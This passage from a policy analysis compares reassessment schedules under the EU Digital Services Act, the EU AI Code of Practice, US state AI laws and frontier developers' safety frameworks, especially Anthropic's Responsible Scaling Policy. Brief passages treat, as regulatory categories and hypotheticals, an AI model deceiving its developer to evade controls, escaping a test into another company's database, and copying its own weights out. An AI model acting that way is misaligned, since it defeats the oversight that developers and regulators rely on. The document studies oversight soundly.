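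On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, and whether it sent a separate risk assessment before deploying Grok's functions (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It also extended a December 2023 investigation into the systems that choose which posts users see. Bitdefender's *EU Opens Probe into Grok Image Manipulation and X’s Recommender System* reported that the Commission could impose interim measures if X failed to make "meaningful adjustments".

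The investigation had lasted more than ten months by 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle described the outcome as still open. The whole TikTok Lite case took about a third as long. TikTok could end that case by dropping a product trial in two countries, whereas Grok is part of X's main service. X also added Grok's functions in stages, so the Commission may have to decide which stage needed its own assessment.

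The yearly cycle didn't fill the gap. Vergnolle read X's three annual reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a possible risk. Only the first, from 2023, came too early to do so. After examining the legal and technical links between X and Grok, Vergnolle concluded that Grok is either part of X or a "related system", which the law also covers. This is one scholar's reading. X might argue that Grok is a separate service, and the Commission has yet to rule on the question.

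If Vergnolle is right, a decision about scope kept both the yearly and the pre-launch triggers from working. A company that leaves a product out of its yearly assessment is unlikely to assess the product's new features before launch. Repeating a scheduled review more often can't make up for missed signals about a product that the review excludes.

The EU has since banned AI "nudification" tools, effective December 2026. A ban doesn't depend on a platform's forecast of its own risks, which makes it easier to apply to a harm that lawmakers already recognise. Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is better than enforcing existing ones. A ban on one kind of tool also won't help with the next unexpected feature.

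### How good are the published assessments?

The reports are hard to compare because the law gives little guidance on method and platforms have set their own scope. X's reports leave out its chatbot, so a low rating for X would not mean the same thing as a low rating for a platform that included its chatbot.

Some reports also interpret their subject narrowly. Vergnolle found that X treated the protection of minors mainly as checking users' ages and controlling children's access to the platform. That approach barely addresses adults who make abusive images of children. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item" because it judged its controls adequate.

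Changes from one year to the next can be small even when a problem is serious. In December 2026 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticised how Meta handled scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had identified the risk, but it "remained largely unchanged" over four annual assessments. The Commission thought Meta had not properly examined tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated videos or images of public figures seeming to recommend an investment. The findings are preliminary, and Meta can still contest them.

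Meta seems to have found this fault by 2023 and left much of it unfixed, so a shorter interval would mainly have produced more reports of the same risk. A better rule might require a company that reports the same risk two years in a row to explain why its measures haven't reduced it.

Officials were more positive about the platforms as a group. Their first report on recurring systemic risks judged the platforms' management of those risks generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*. But the report relied on data from the platforms, so officials were unlikely to find a risk that a platform had left out. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique focused on social media, argues that the report covers both risks and remedies inadequately. The Commission's later findings against Meta also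 make the favourable judgement harder to accept.

### ChatGPT joins the schedule

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service to come under these rules. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

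OpenAI's first risk assessment is due in January 2027 and its second a year later. If the first audit report arrives in January 2028, OpenAI can wait until about April 2028 to publish the first assessment. By then, OpenAI will probably have changed the model behind ChatGPT several times.

It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, while many conversations involve no search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system". The Commission faces the same question of scope with Grok, so its decision there could affect what OpenAI has to assess.

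The pre-launch duty may also fit AI models badly because it applies to new "functionalities". If OpenAI puts a much more capable model in the same chat window, it could argue that it has deployed no new function. The Commission could reply that the model can now do things it couldn't do before. Until this is settled, OpenAI has to decide whether a model upgrade needs its own assessment. That assessment would not be the only check on an upgrade, because a separate EU code of practice covers the most severe risks from AI models.

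The pre-launch duty also doesn't cover features launched before January. OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe a few weeks before the designation. It must cover the adverts in its first full assessment, but the law didn't require it to assess their risks before launch.

### Which problems did each trigger find?

The yearly cycle has worked best on problems already present in a service. No launch would have prompted a new look at TikTok's main video feed, but the fixed deadline made TikTok submit a report that the Commission could question. In November 2026 the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* its preliminary finding that the feed draws users into a "rabbit hole". This came more than three years after TikTok's report, so the delay came from the investigation rather than the wait for an assessment.

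The pre-launch duty is better suited to new features, but the public record probably makes it look less effective than it is. TikTok Lite and Grok became public cases because the Commission suspected something had gone wrong. If a platform assessed a risky feature and quietly dropped it, the decision would not appear in the enforcement record. TikTok's March 2024 document was labelled "No.2", which suggests the company had already prepared at least one other assessment of this kind. Nobody outside the platforms and the Commission can tell how many launches the duty has changed.

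The larger gap in the record is about the features that platforms judged not to be critical. A regulator could require each company to keep a dated list of its launches, with a sentence or two on why each did or didn't need an assessment. The regulator could then check a random sample. For an AI developer, the list would include model upgrades and new tools. The list would take little work to keep, and a product missing from it would be easier to spot than a risk missing from a long report.

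## What reassessment schedules have AI developers set, and did they keep them?

The EU set review dates for online platforms by law, whereas frontier AI developers began choosing their own in 2023, in voluntary safety frameworks that they can rewrite. Anthropic's schedule is the easiest to trace because the company keeps old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, with notes on what changed.

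| Version | In force from | What set the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A fourfold rise, or six months of improvements made after initial training |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | The same interval, but a report can describe the position up to 30 days before publication |

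### The three-month rule and the late evaluation

Anthropic's first policy scheduled tests for dangerous capabilities using both an event trigger (a fourfold rise in effective compute) and a three-month time limit.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It said the delay had improved them by giving its teams more time for elicitation (getting a model to show its full ability in a test). Some evaluations still lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk.

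A three-day delay matters little in a three-month cycle. The missing techniques are more worrying, because a test that doesn't draw out a model's full ability can miss a dangerous skill even if it is done on time.

Version 2.0 lengthened the interval from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter cycle had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

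We can check this reasoning with the formula for reviews that miss faults. If thorough reviews find everything and hurried ones miss faults at random, doubling the interval reduces average exposure only if the hurried reviews miss more than a third of faults. If hurried reviews miss the same faults every time, doubling the interval reduces exposure even when they miss a much smaller share. Anthropic's explanation fits repeated misses better than random ones, since it cites poor methods as well as a lack of time. Anthropic gives no estimate of what the hurried tests missed.

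### How the six-month rule worked

By version 2.2, in May 2025, the policy set out two stages of assessment. A preliminary assessment checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if its performance had improved by at least as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would bring, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. If it met neither condition, the policy required no further testing, though the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment.

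Anthropic counted the six months in calendar time because it had no measure of how much those improvements added. The second condition is therefore a calendar trigger in practice, although it is worded as an event trigger.

Anthropic aimed to finish the comprehensive assessment and decide what to do within about a month. Its staff also had to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round with further training and better elicitation. If a model was only just below a danger threshold, the officer could allow less than the usual fourfold increase before stronger safeguards were in place. Those safeguards were on a slower schedule, with fresh approval needed at least once a year.

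This policy required Anthropic to test its models on time. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it also had to act as though the model had crossed it and strengthen the safeguards.

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it added a commitment to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026 and acknowledged that it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It replaced the whole schedule two weeks later.

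### From testing deadlines to publication deadlines

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the fourfold trigger and the six-month testing rule with a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In practice, only the six-month maximum constrains Anthropic, since few people would object to an early report.

Under the old rule, the company had to do a comprehensive assessment after a large enough gain in capability, even if nobody outside the company knew the model existed. A Risk Report must include evaluations of every model it covers, but the company no longer has to run new tests after a set amount of progress.

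The new rule is stricter in other respects. A Risk Report must cover safeguards as well as model capabilities, so Anthropic must re-examine its safeguards at least every six months instead of every year. The report must also state the overall level of risk, explain whether the benefits justify it, and discuss important changes to the safeguards since the previous report. The older policy required a public summary of some of this material, but it didn't require anything as broad on a fixed date.

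Between reports, Anthropic must publish an "off-cycle" analysis of a single model in two situations. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest, defines them as follows:

- Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- Anthropic determines that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks than all those models, either by acting against its developer's intentions in high-stakes settings or by automating AI research. The analysis is then due within 30 days.

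Both rules depend on Anthropic's view of what is "significant". The 30 days begin when the company makes its determination, not when staff start using the model. If that took two months, Anthropic could publish three months after staff began using the model and still be on time. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to disclose the date of the determination, which an outsider would need to check the deadline.

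Under version 3.0, Anthropic compared a newly released model with those in its latest Risk Report. It now also counts models it has analysed elsewhere, such as in a system card, the document that accompanies a release. The baseline can therefore include newer models before the next Risk Report.

Neither situation involves a failed safeguard. Anthropic must track important departures from the safeguards it has described, but it can generally wait until the next Risk Report to disclose them.

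Version 3.4 also introduced a "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. A Risk Report only has to be complete up to that date. Anthropic wanted the reports to be more thorough than system cards and didn't want to add very recent developments at short notice. But if the company changes a safeguard the day after the coverage date, it can leave the change out of that report and not disclose it until the next one, seven months later.

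### Did the Risk Reports arrive on time?

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. The second came out on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If the first appeared with the new policy on 24 February, the reports were 171 days apart, ten days inside the six-month limit. The second report covered the period up to 15 July, 30 days before publication. Anthropic met both deadlines but used nearly all the time they allowed. A third report is due by 14 February 2027.

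One completed interval is too little evidence to judge whether Anthropic will keep to its schedule, but it shows that a report can be on time and still be wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described a safeguard gap that lasted eleven months and was still open when the first Risk Report came out. That report had not listed the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude as a source of risk. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

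Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems remained unknown. The problem was outside the scope of the February report, much as Grok was left out of X's yearly assessments.

The August report, the next one scheduled, also publicly disclosed a second failure on the same platforms. Anthropic had confirmed the failure after a tip from outside the company in April.

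The August report covered an unreleased system, "Model 2", that is more capable than Claude Mythos 5. A schedule tied only to public releases would have left it out. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities could change suddenly with scale. The old fourfold trigger would have required a new assessment partway through a large scale-up, whereas a six-month publication date may fall well after the scale-up.

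Reports come out every six months, and readers waited more than a third of that time for each of two outside reviews. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its review of the February report's section on automated research on 8 May, about ten weeks after the report (METR, 2026). It published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) 67 days after the August report. The policy asks formal external reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, but it requires such a review only in limited circumstances.

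Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. This let them test the reasoning but gave them little chance of finding a platform the company had forgotten to mention. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

### What other developers promised

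OpenAI's first framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. A 64-fold increase in effective compute would trigger six rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's. Such different intervals among companies building similar models suggest that the numbers were closer to rules of thumb than to calculated intervals.

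The later frameworks are less specific. OpenAI's 2025 version focuses on new deployments instead of compute doublings, and in 2026 the company added reviews at set stages of development. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers change their frameworks, Zhu (2026) found another change in OpenAI's 2025 version. Under a footnote, fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model below the "High" danger threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The changelog's twelve items don't include this change, although fine-tuning can make a safety argument outdated.

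Google's description of its tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro refers only to "regular intervals", without stating their length. The company can still test often, but outsiders can't tell whether a test is late.

In 2024, Naver, a South Korean internet company, aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Its second framework replaces these numerical triggers with an assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards. Naver announced at least one part of this change, the replacement of the performance criterion.

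Microsoft had promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Microsoft described this in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The EU's code for general-purpose AI requires a framework assessment at least once a year, so this legal minimum may have led Microsoft to relax its stricter schedule.

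Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a review of whether it met its early testing targets, so the three-day delay that Anthropic disclosed is not evidence that it was less punctual than its competitors.

### How openly do developers change the rules?

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, which came from seven of the developers. Zhu traced 710 commitments and, for each material change, asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

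The developers published such an account for eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes:

| How the developer's account treated the change | Share of changes |
|---|---|
| Announced it clearly | 36% |
| Mentioned the commitment or its general type, but not what happened to it | 34% |
| Did not mention it | 30% |

The last two rows add up to Zhu's main result, that developers did not clearly announce 64% of material changes. All four revisions without any account came from xAI.

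Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments, and counting them as changes lowers the share to about 48%. Neither percentage shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because a new promise to publish a plan doesn't make up for a dropped promise to pause training.

Developers failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Most of that difference comes from vague announcements, since the shares they didn't announce at all were similar, at 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings.

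Developers left out only 18% of changes to triggers and thresholds completely, the lowest share of any category, but didn't clearly announce 60%. For example, when Anthropic announced version 3.0, it gave the new interval of three to six months but didn't say that it had removed the fourfold trigger. By contrast, when Anthropic lengthened its interval in 2024, it gave the old figure, the new figure and the reason in its changelog.

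Version 3.0 made 86 material changes, and Anthropic did not clearly announce 58 of them. Anthropic also did not publish a redline (a marked-up copy showing every edit) for this version, though it has done so for five smaller revisions.

Small changes of wording can matter as much as a deleted number. Zhu gives the example of a framework under which red-teaming (testing by people who try to break the safeguards) would update the safety case. In the later version, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". This change removed the requirement to update the case and left the decision to the developer.

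The study's coding has a serious weakness. Anthropic's model Claude made the first pass through the 710 commitments, and other runs and versions of Claude did the reliability checks. No human other than Zhu coded the changes independently, and Zhu also wrote the rules and settled the disagreements. Anthropic was the study's main subject as well, since two of its revisions supplied 165 of the 392 changes.

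The two additional Claude models agreed with Zhu's codes on whether a developer had announced a change at a score of only about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. After Zhu re-examined 249 disputed cases, the share of changes that developers hadn't mentioned fell from 53% to 30%, while the share they hadn't clearly announced fell only from 67% to 64%. The 64% figure therefore looks more reliable than the 30% figure. The fourfold trigger was one of the disputed cases, and Zhu moved it from "silent" to "partially announced". Zhu published the passages behind each decision, so readers can check individual cases themselves.

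### Can a company bind itself to a schedule it can rewrite?

After the first year, Anthropic concluded that its policies needed more flexibility, and it found that specific testing methods could become outdated as research progressed. It also justified flexibility in version 3.0 by arguing that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic said it wanted difficult commitments that it could achieve on its own.

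The argument about competition is a better reason to drop a promise to pause than to drop a testing trigger. Testing takes time and staff, but a company can do it without stopping work for months. Anthropic had a more direct reason to doubt the fourfold trigger, because in 2025 it still described how to measure effective compute as an open research question. That would justify replacing the measure, but it is a weaker reason for having no numerical capability trigger at all.

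In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that the new version broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and called flexibility the new version's fundamental design principle. The objection also applies to schedules, because a deadline doesn't constrain a company that can extend it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic finished an evaluation late and then doubled the interval. Its explanation is plausible, but a company that just wanted less work could have done the same.

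GovAI was more sympathetic. It preferred that a company be honest about its constraints rather than make commitments it wouldn't keep, but it worried that other developers would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also pointed out that Risk Reports still depend largely on what the company chooses to report.

Under Anthropic's own rules, its board must approve changes to the policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but doesn't judge whether Anthropic should have changed the policy.

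A schedule may affect a company's behaviour even if the company can rewrite it. The second Risk Report came out ten days before its deadline, which is weak evidence that the deadline influenced the timing. The report also changed the mind of one critic, thezvi, who wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that early scepticism about the reports had been wrong because Anthropic was disclosing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to. That view assumed Anthropic wasn't leaving out the worst information.

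Version 3.4's coverage-date rule took effect on 8 July, five weeks before the second Risk Report, and applied to that report. Anthropic had therefore relaxed the terms of a report that was nearly due. A company could make its schedule more binding by delaying any loosening until after the next report. It could then still learn from experience but could not ease a deadline it was about to miss. Zhu proposes that developers also list every material change and whether it loosens or tightens the policy. For version 3.0, that list would have had to include the end of the fourfold trigger.

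## What do laws and codes require of frontier AI developers?

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has set some review dates for frontier AI developers since July 2025, and California law has done so since January 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The state laws require developers to review their frameworks every year. Only the EU code limits how long the safety argument for a particular model can go without an update, and it allows three exceptions.

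The EU code is voluntary. The European Commission has accepted it as an adequate way for companies to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

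### Light checks and full assessments in the EU code

The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) covers "systemic risks" from the most advanced models. It divides risk assessment into light checks and full assessments. Under Measure 1.2, a developer runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computation used to produce answers) or affordances (roughly, the model's tools and permissions). The developer also monitors the model after release and tracks serious incidents. Depending on what it finds, it must widen or deepen the assessment, or carry out a full one.

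In a full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete the assessment before placing the model on the market, and repeat it whenever Measure 7.6 requires an updated Model Report.

The code doesn't set how often the light checks should happen. Measure 1.1 requires each developer to describe and justify its trigger points in its framework, which goes unredacted to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. This improves on phrases like "regular intervals", at least for the regulator. The developer must also estimate in the framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. It could use that estimate to space its light checks, much as maintenance engineers use the P-F interval.

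Even in a "full" assessment, a developer doesn't have to repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is "still appropriate". This saves a lot of work when the change is small. But the developer decides which parts are still appropriate, and it may not recheck a premise that has become false without anyone noticing.

### When a Model Report needs an update

The Model Report explains why the risks from a model are acceptable, so it is the closest thing in the code to a safety argument. Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update it on reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. The code gives five examples:

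- A condition that the developer listed in advance has come true.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference compute.
- The way people use the model, or the systems they build it into, has changed materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
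- Other developments suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate, or have greatly improved the available tests.

The first example lets a developer define its own triggers before it is under pressure to launch a model. The fourth also covers similar models, so a failure at a competitor can count as a trigger, much as cracks at the Oconee nuclear plant led to the inspection at Davis-Besse. The fifth covers new knowledge about a threat.

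A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the assessment and the update before making the change available on the market. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" from when it becomes aware of the problem. If a stranger posts a jailbreak online, for example, the developer has no fixed deadline for the assessment and update, although exposure starts immediately.

The calendar trigger comes on top of these. If a model is among the developer's most capable on the market, the AI Office must receive an updated report at least every six months. A hidden fault that only this update could reveal would last three months on average before the update came due. The developer can skip the update in any of three cases:

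- The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- For every systemic risk, the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

The first exception weakens the rule where a fixed review date would be most useful. Developers can easily see when a model has changed, but they need scheduled reviews to find faults that arise while the model stays the same, such as a filter that attackers have learned to get past. The five grounds for an update still apply to those faults, but only once somebody has noticed them.

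The second exception avoids assessing a model that is about to be replaced, but it relies on a planned launch, and launches are sometimes delayed. The old model may also stay on sale for months after its successor arrives. The third exception saves repeated work on near-copies of a safe model, but makes them all depend on one safety argument.

An update made for some other reason also seems to restart the six-month period, since the EU code requires only an updated report at least that often. A developer that added a tool every five months could reassess only what each tool affected, reuse the rest as "still appropriate", and never reach the six-month limit. British offshore regulators, by contrast, don't let the acceptance of a material change postpone the five-yearly review.

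The AI Office doesn't approve a model before launch. The developer normally sends the office its Model Report by the launch date and any update within five business days of confirming it. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay.

Serious incidents have separate reporting deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

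- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

These deadlines are for telling the regulator what happened. The developer then has to decide whether the incident undermines its safety argument.

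### The yearly look at the framework

Measure 1.3 sets a separate hybrid schedule for reviewing the framework. The developer must assess the framework every 12 months from the date it placed the model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that staff aren't following it. Those grounds could include a near miss or an upcoming change in how the company develops models.

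The assessment covers adequacy and adherence. For adequacy, the developer considers whether its processes suit its current models and those it expects over the next 12 months. For adherence, it lists each departure from the framework since the last assessment, with the reasons. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that it once finished an evaluation three days late. The code would require every signatory to record such a lapse if its framework set the deadline.

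Each update to the framework must include a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. The study of framework revisions in the previous section shows how much a changelog can leave out, so the value of this rule depends on whether the AI Office compares the old and new versions itself.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. If better algorithms let a company build an equally dangerous model with less computation, the law doesn't cover that model. Most of the timing rules apply only to "large frontier developers", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets four of them:

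- The developer reviews its framework at least once a year and updates it "as appropriate".
- If it makes a material modification, it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.
- It publishes a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, with a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk.
- Every three months, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company.

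The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material modification". The developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. It can also replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing.

California goes further than the EU code on internal use, because the code requires no Model Report until a model reaches the market. The state may learn about a powerful new model from the quarterly summary before customers can use it, but the public won't, because these summaries are confidential. Earlier versions of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to a California Assembly analysis. The rule covers "any assessment", so it sets when the developer must report its findings but leaves the frequency of assessments to the developer's framework.

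AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the whole act, shows that the incident trigger is narrow. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the act defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore have nothing to report if its model broke out of a test and entered another company's database without hurting anyone or deceiving the developer. Under the EU code, the same event could be a serious cybersecurity breach, and even a near miss can be a reason to update the Model Report.

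The most useful part of California's law for scheduling is a penalty of up to $1 million for a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. If a developer's framework said it would reassess its safety argument every six months, it would be legally bound to do so. It could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the change and a reason. However, a precise promise carries a legal risk that a vague one doesn't, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to remove the six-month interval.

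### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. The amendments, signed in March 2026, bring the act close to California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original figures, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

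The New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) repeats almost word for word California's yearly framework review, 30-day rule and reports at deployment. Two of its timing rules are stricter than California's. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and it can depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries only if the state agrees. An office within the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can add reporting requirements by regulation.

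New York also sets one expiry date, but it applies to a developer's disclosure statement and not to the safety argument for its model. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, which contains the company's names, addresses, owners and contact details. The developer must renew it every two years, when ownership of the model changes, or when the information in it changes materially, whichever comes first. An out-of-date address can therefore end the developer's permission to operate. The schedule combines a fixed interval with event triggers, and it has the expiry date that Britain dropped from its offshore safety cases in 2005.

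Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, after votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Its law copies most of New York's timing rules but requires a disclosure statement every year instead of every two years. It also requires an annual independent audit, starting in January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so few large developers could avoid these laws by staying out of those states.

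Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted documents, may have no financial interest in the developer, and receives the same fee whatever the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, and therefore with its own framework. For the first time, an outsider would routinely find out whether a company's tests were late. The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the tests were adequate or the safety argument is sound, so a developer that repeated an inadequate test on time could still get a clean report.

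### The requirements side by side

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three states' laws and describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table compares their timing rules with the EU code's.

| What the developer reviews or reports | How often | On what events | Who sees it | Penalty |
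|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU code:** framework | 12 months | Reasonable grounds to doubt that it is adequate or that staff follow it | AI Office; summary for the public where necessary | None in the code; the Commission enforces the AI Act |
| **EU code:** Model Report | 6 months for the most capable models, with three exceptions | Market launch; anything that materially undermines the argument | AI Office; summary for the public where necessary | As above |
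| **California:** framework | 1 year | Criteria the developer sets | Public, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **California:** report on a model | No interval | Launch of a new or substantially modified model | Public, with redactions | As above |
| **California:** internal-use summary | 3 months, or a schedule the developer specifies | None | State emergency office, in confidence | As above |
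| **New York:** the same three items | As California, but the state must agree to any other internal-use schedule | As California | As California, with a financial services office in place of the emergency office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Illinois:** the same three items | As New York | As California | As California, with Illinois's own emergency agency | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
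| **Illinois:** audit of compliance | 1 year, from 2028 | None | Public, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The state penalties are small relative to developers' revenue. The maximum fine for a single violation, $1 million, is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million, the smallest that the main rules cover. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6%. If a developer's framework promised the $2 million reassessment from the earlier example, skipping it and paying the maximum fine for a single violation would save $1 million. A second offence in New York or Illinois could cost $3 million, which would remove the saving. Bad publicity may worry a developer more than either fine.

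### Why a yearly framework review doesn't redo the argument

The amended RAISE Act requires a developer to review its framework every year, which it could do without running any tests. News reports can make such duties sound broader. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* described the original act as requiring "annual safety reviews", which a reader could take to mean a yearly check on each model.

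Suppose the developer in the running example releases its software-writing model in February 2027. In June, researchers find an easily exploited flaw in a program that hospitals everywhere use, so a serious attack now takes only modest skill. The developer hasn't changed the model, and nobody on its safety team connects the flaw to the model.

In California, the first fixed date that could help is the yearly framework review. Say the developer holds it in December and decides that its danger threshold for hacking skill was too high. The act requires it to publish the new threshold and a justification within 30 days, but doesn't require it to compare the model already on sale with that threshold. The developer can leave the February report unchanged until it launches a substantially modified version of the model, unless the framework calls for an earlier reassessment.

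The EU code does better in principle, because the new flaw is a reason to update the Model Report. But the duty to update starts when the developer becomes aware of the problem, and in this example it hasn't. The six-month update would be due in August, but the first exception applies because the model hasn't changed. The next fixed date is the framework assessment in February 2028, eight months after the discovery. If the developer sees a problem with the model then, it must update its Model Report as well.

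The gap between the two kinds of review may persist as more places pass laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks, and a bill in another state could require this without setting a deadline for reassessing a model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, and four months is too short to show whether the timing rules work. Even a model launched on the day those powers began isn't due its first six-monthly update until February 2027. Cases may also move slowly, as the Commission's investigation into Grok under the Digital Services Act was still open after more than ten months.

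Outsiders will also find it hard to follow enforcement of the code. Model Reports go to the AI Office, and the public sees at most a summarised version. Only the AI Office and the developer would know that a six-monthly update was late or that the developer had relied on an exception, whereas anybody can check whether Anthropic's public Risk Report came out on time. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. If the taskforce published how often developers used each exception, outsiders could judge whether the six-month rule has much effect.

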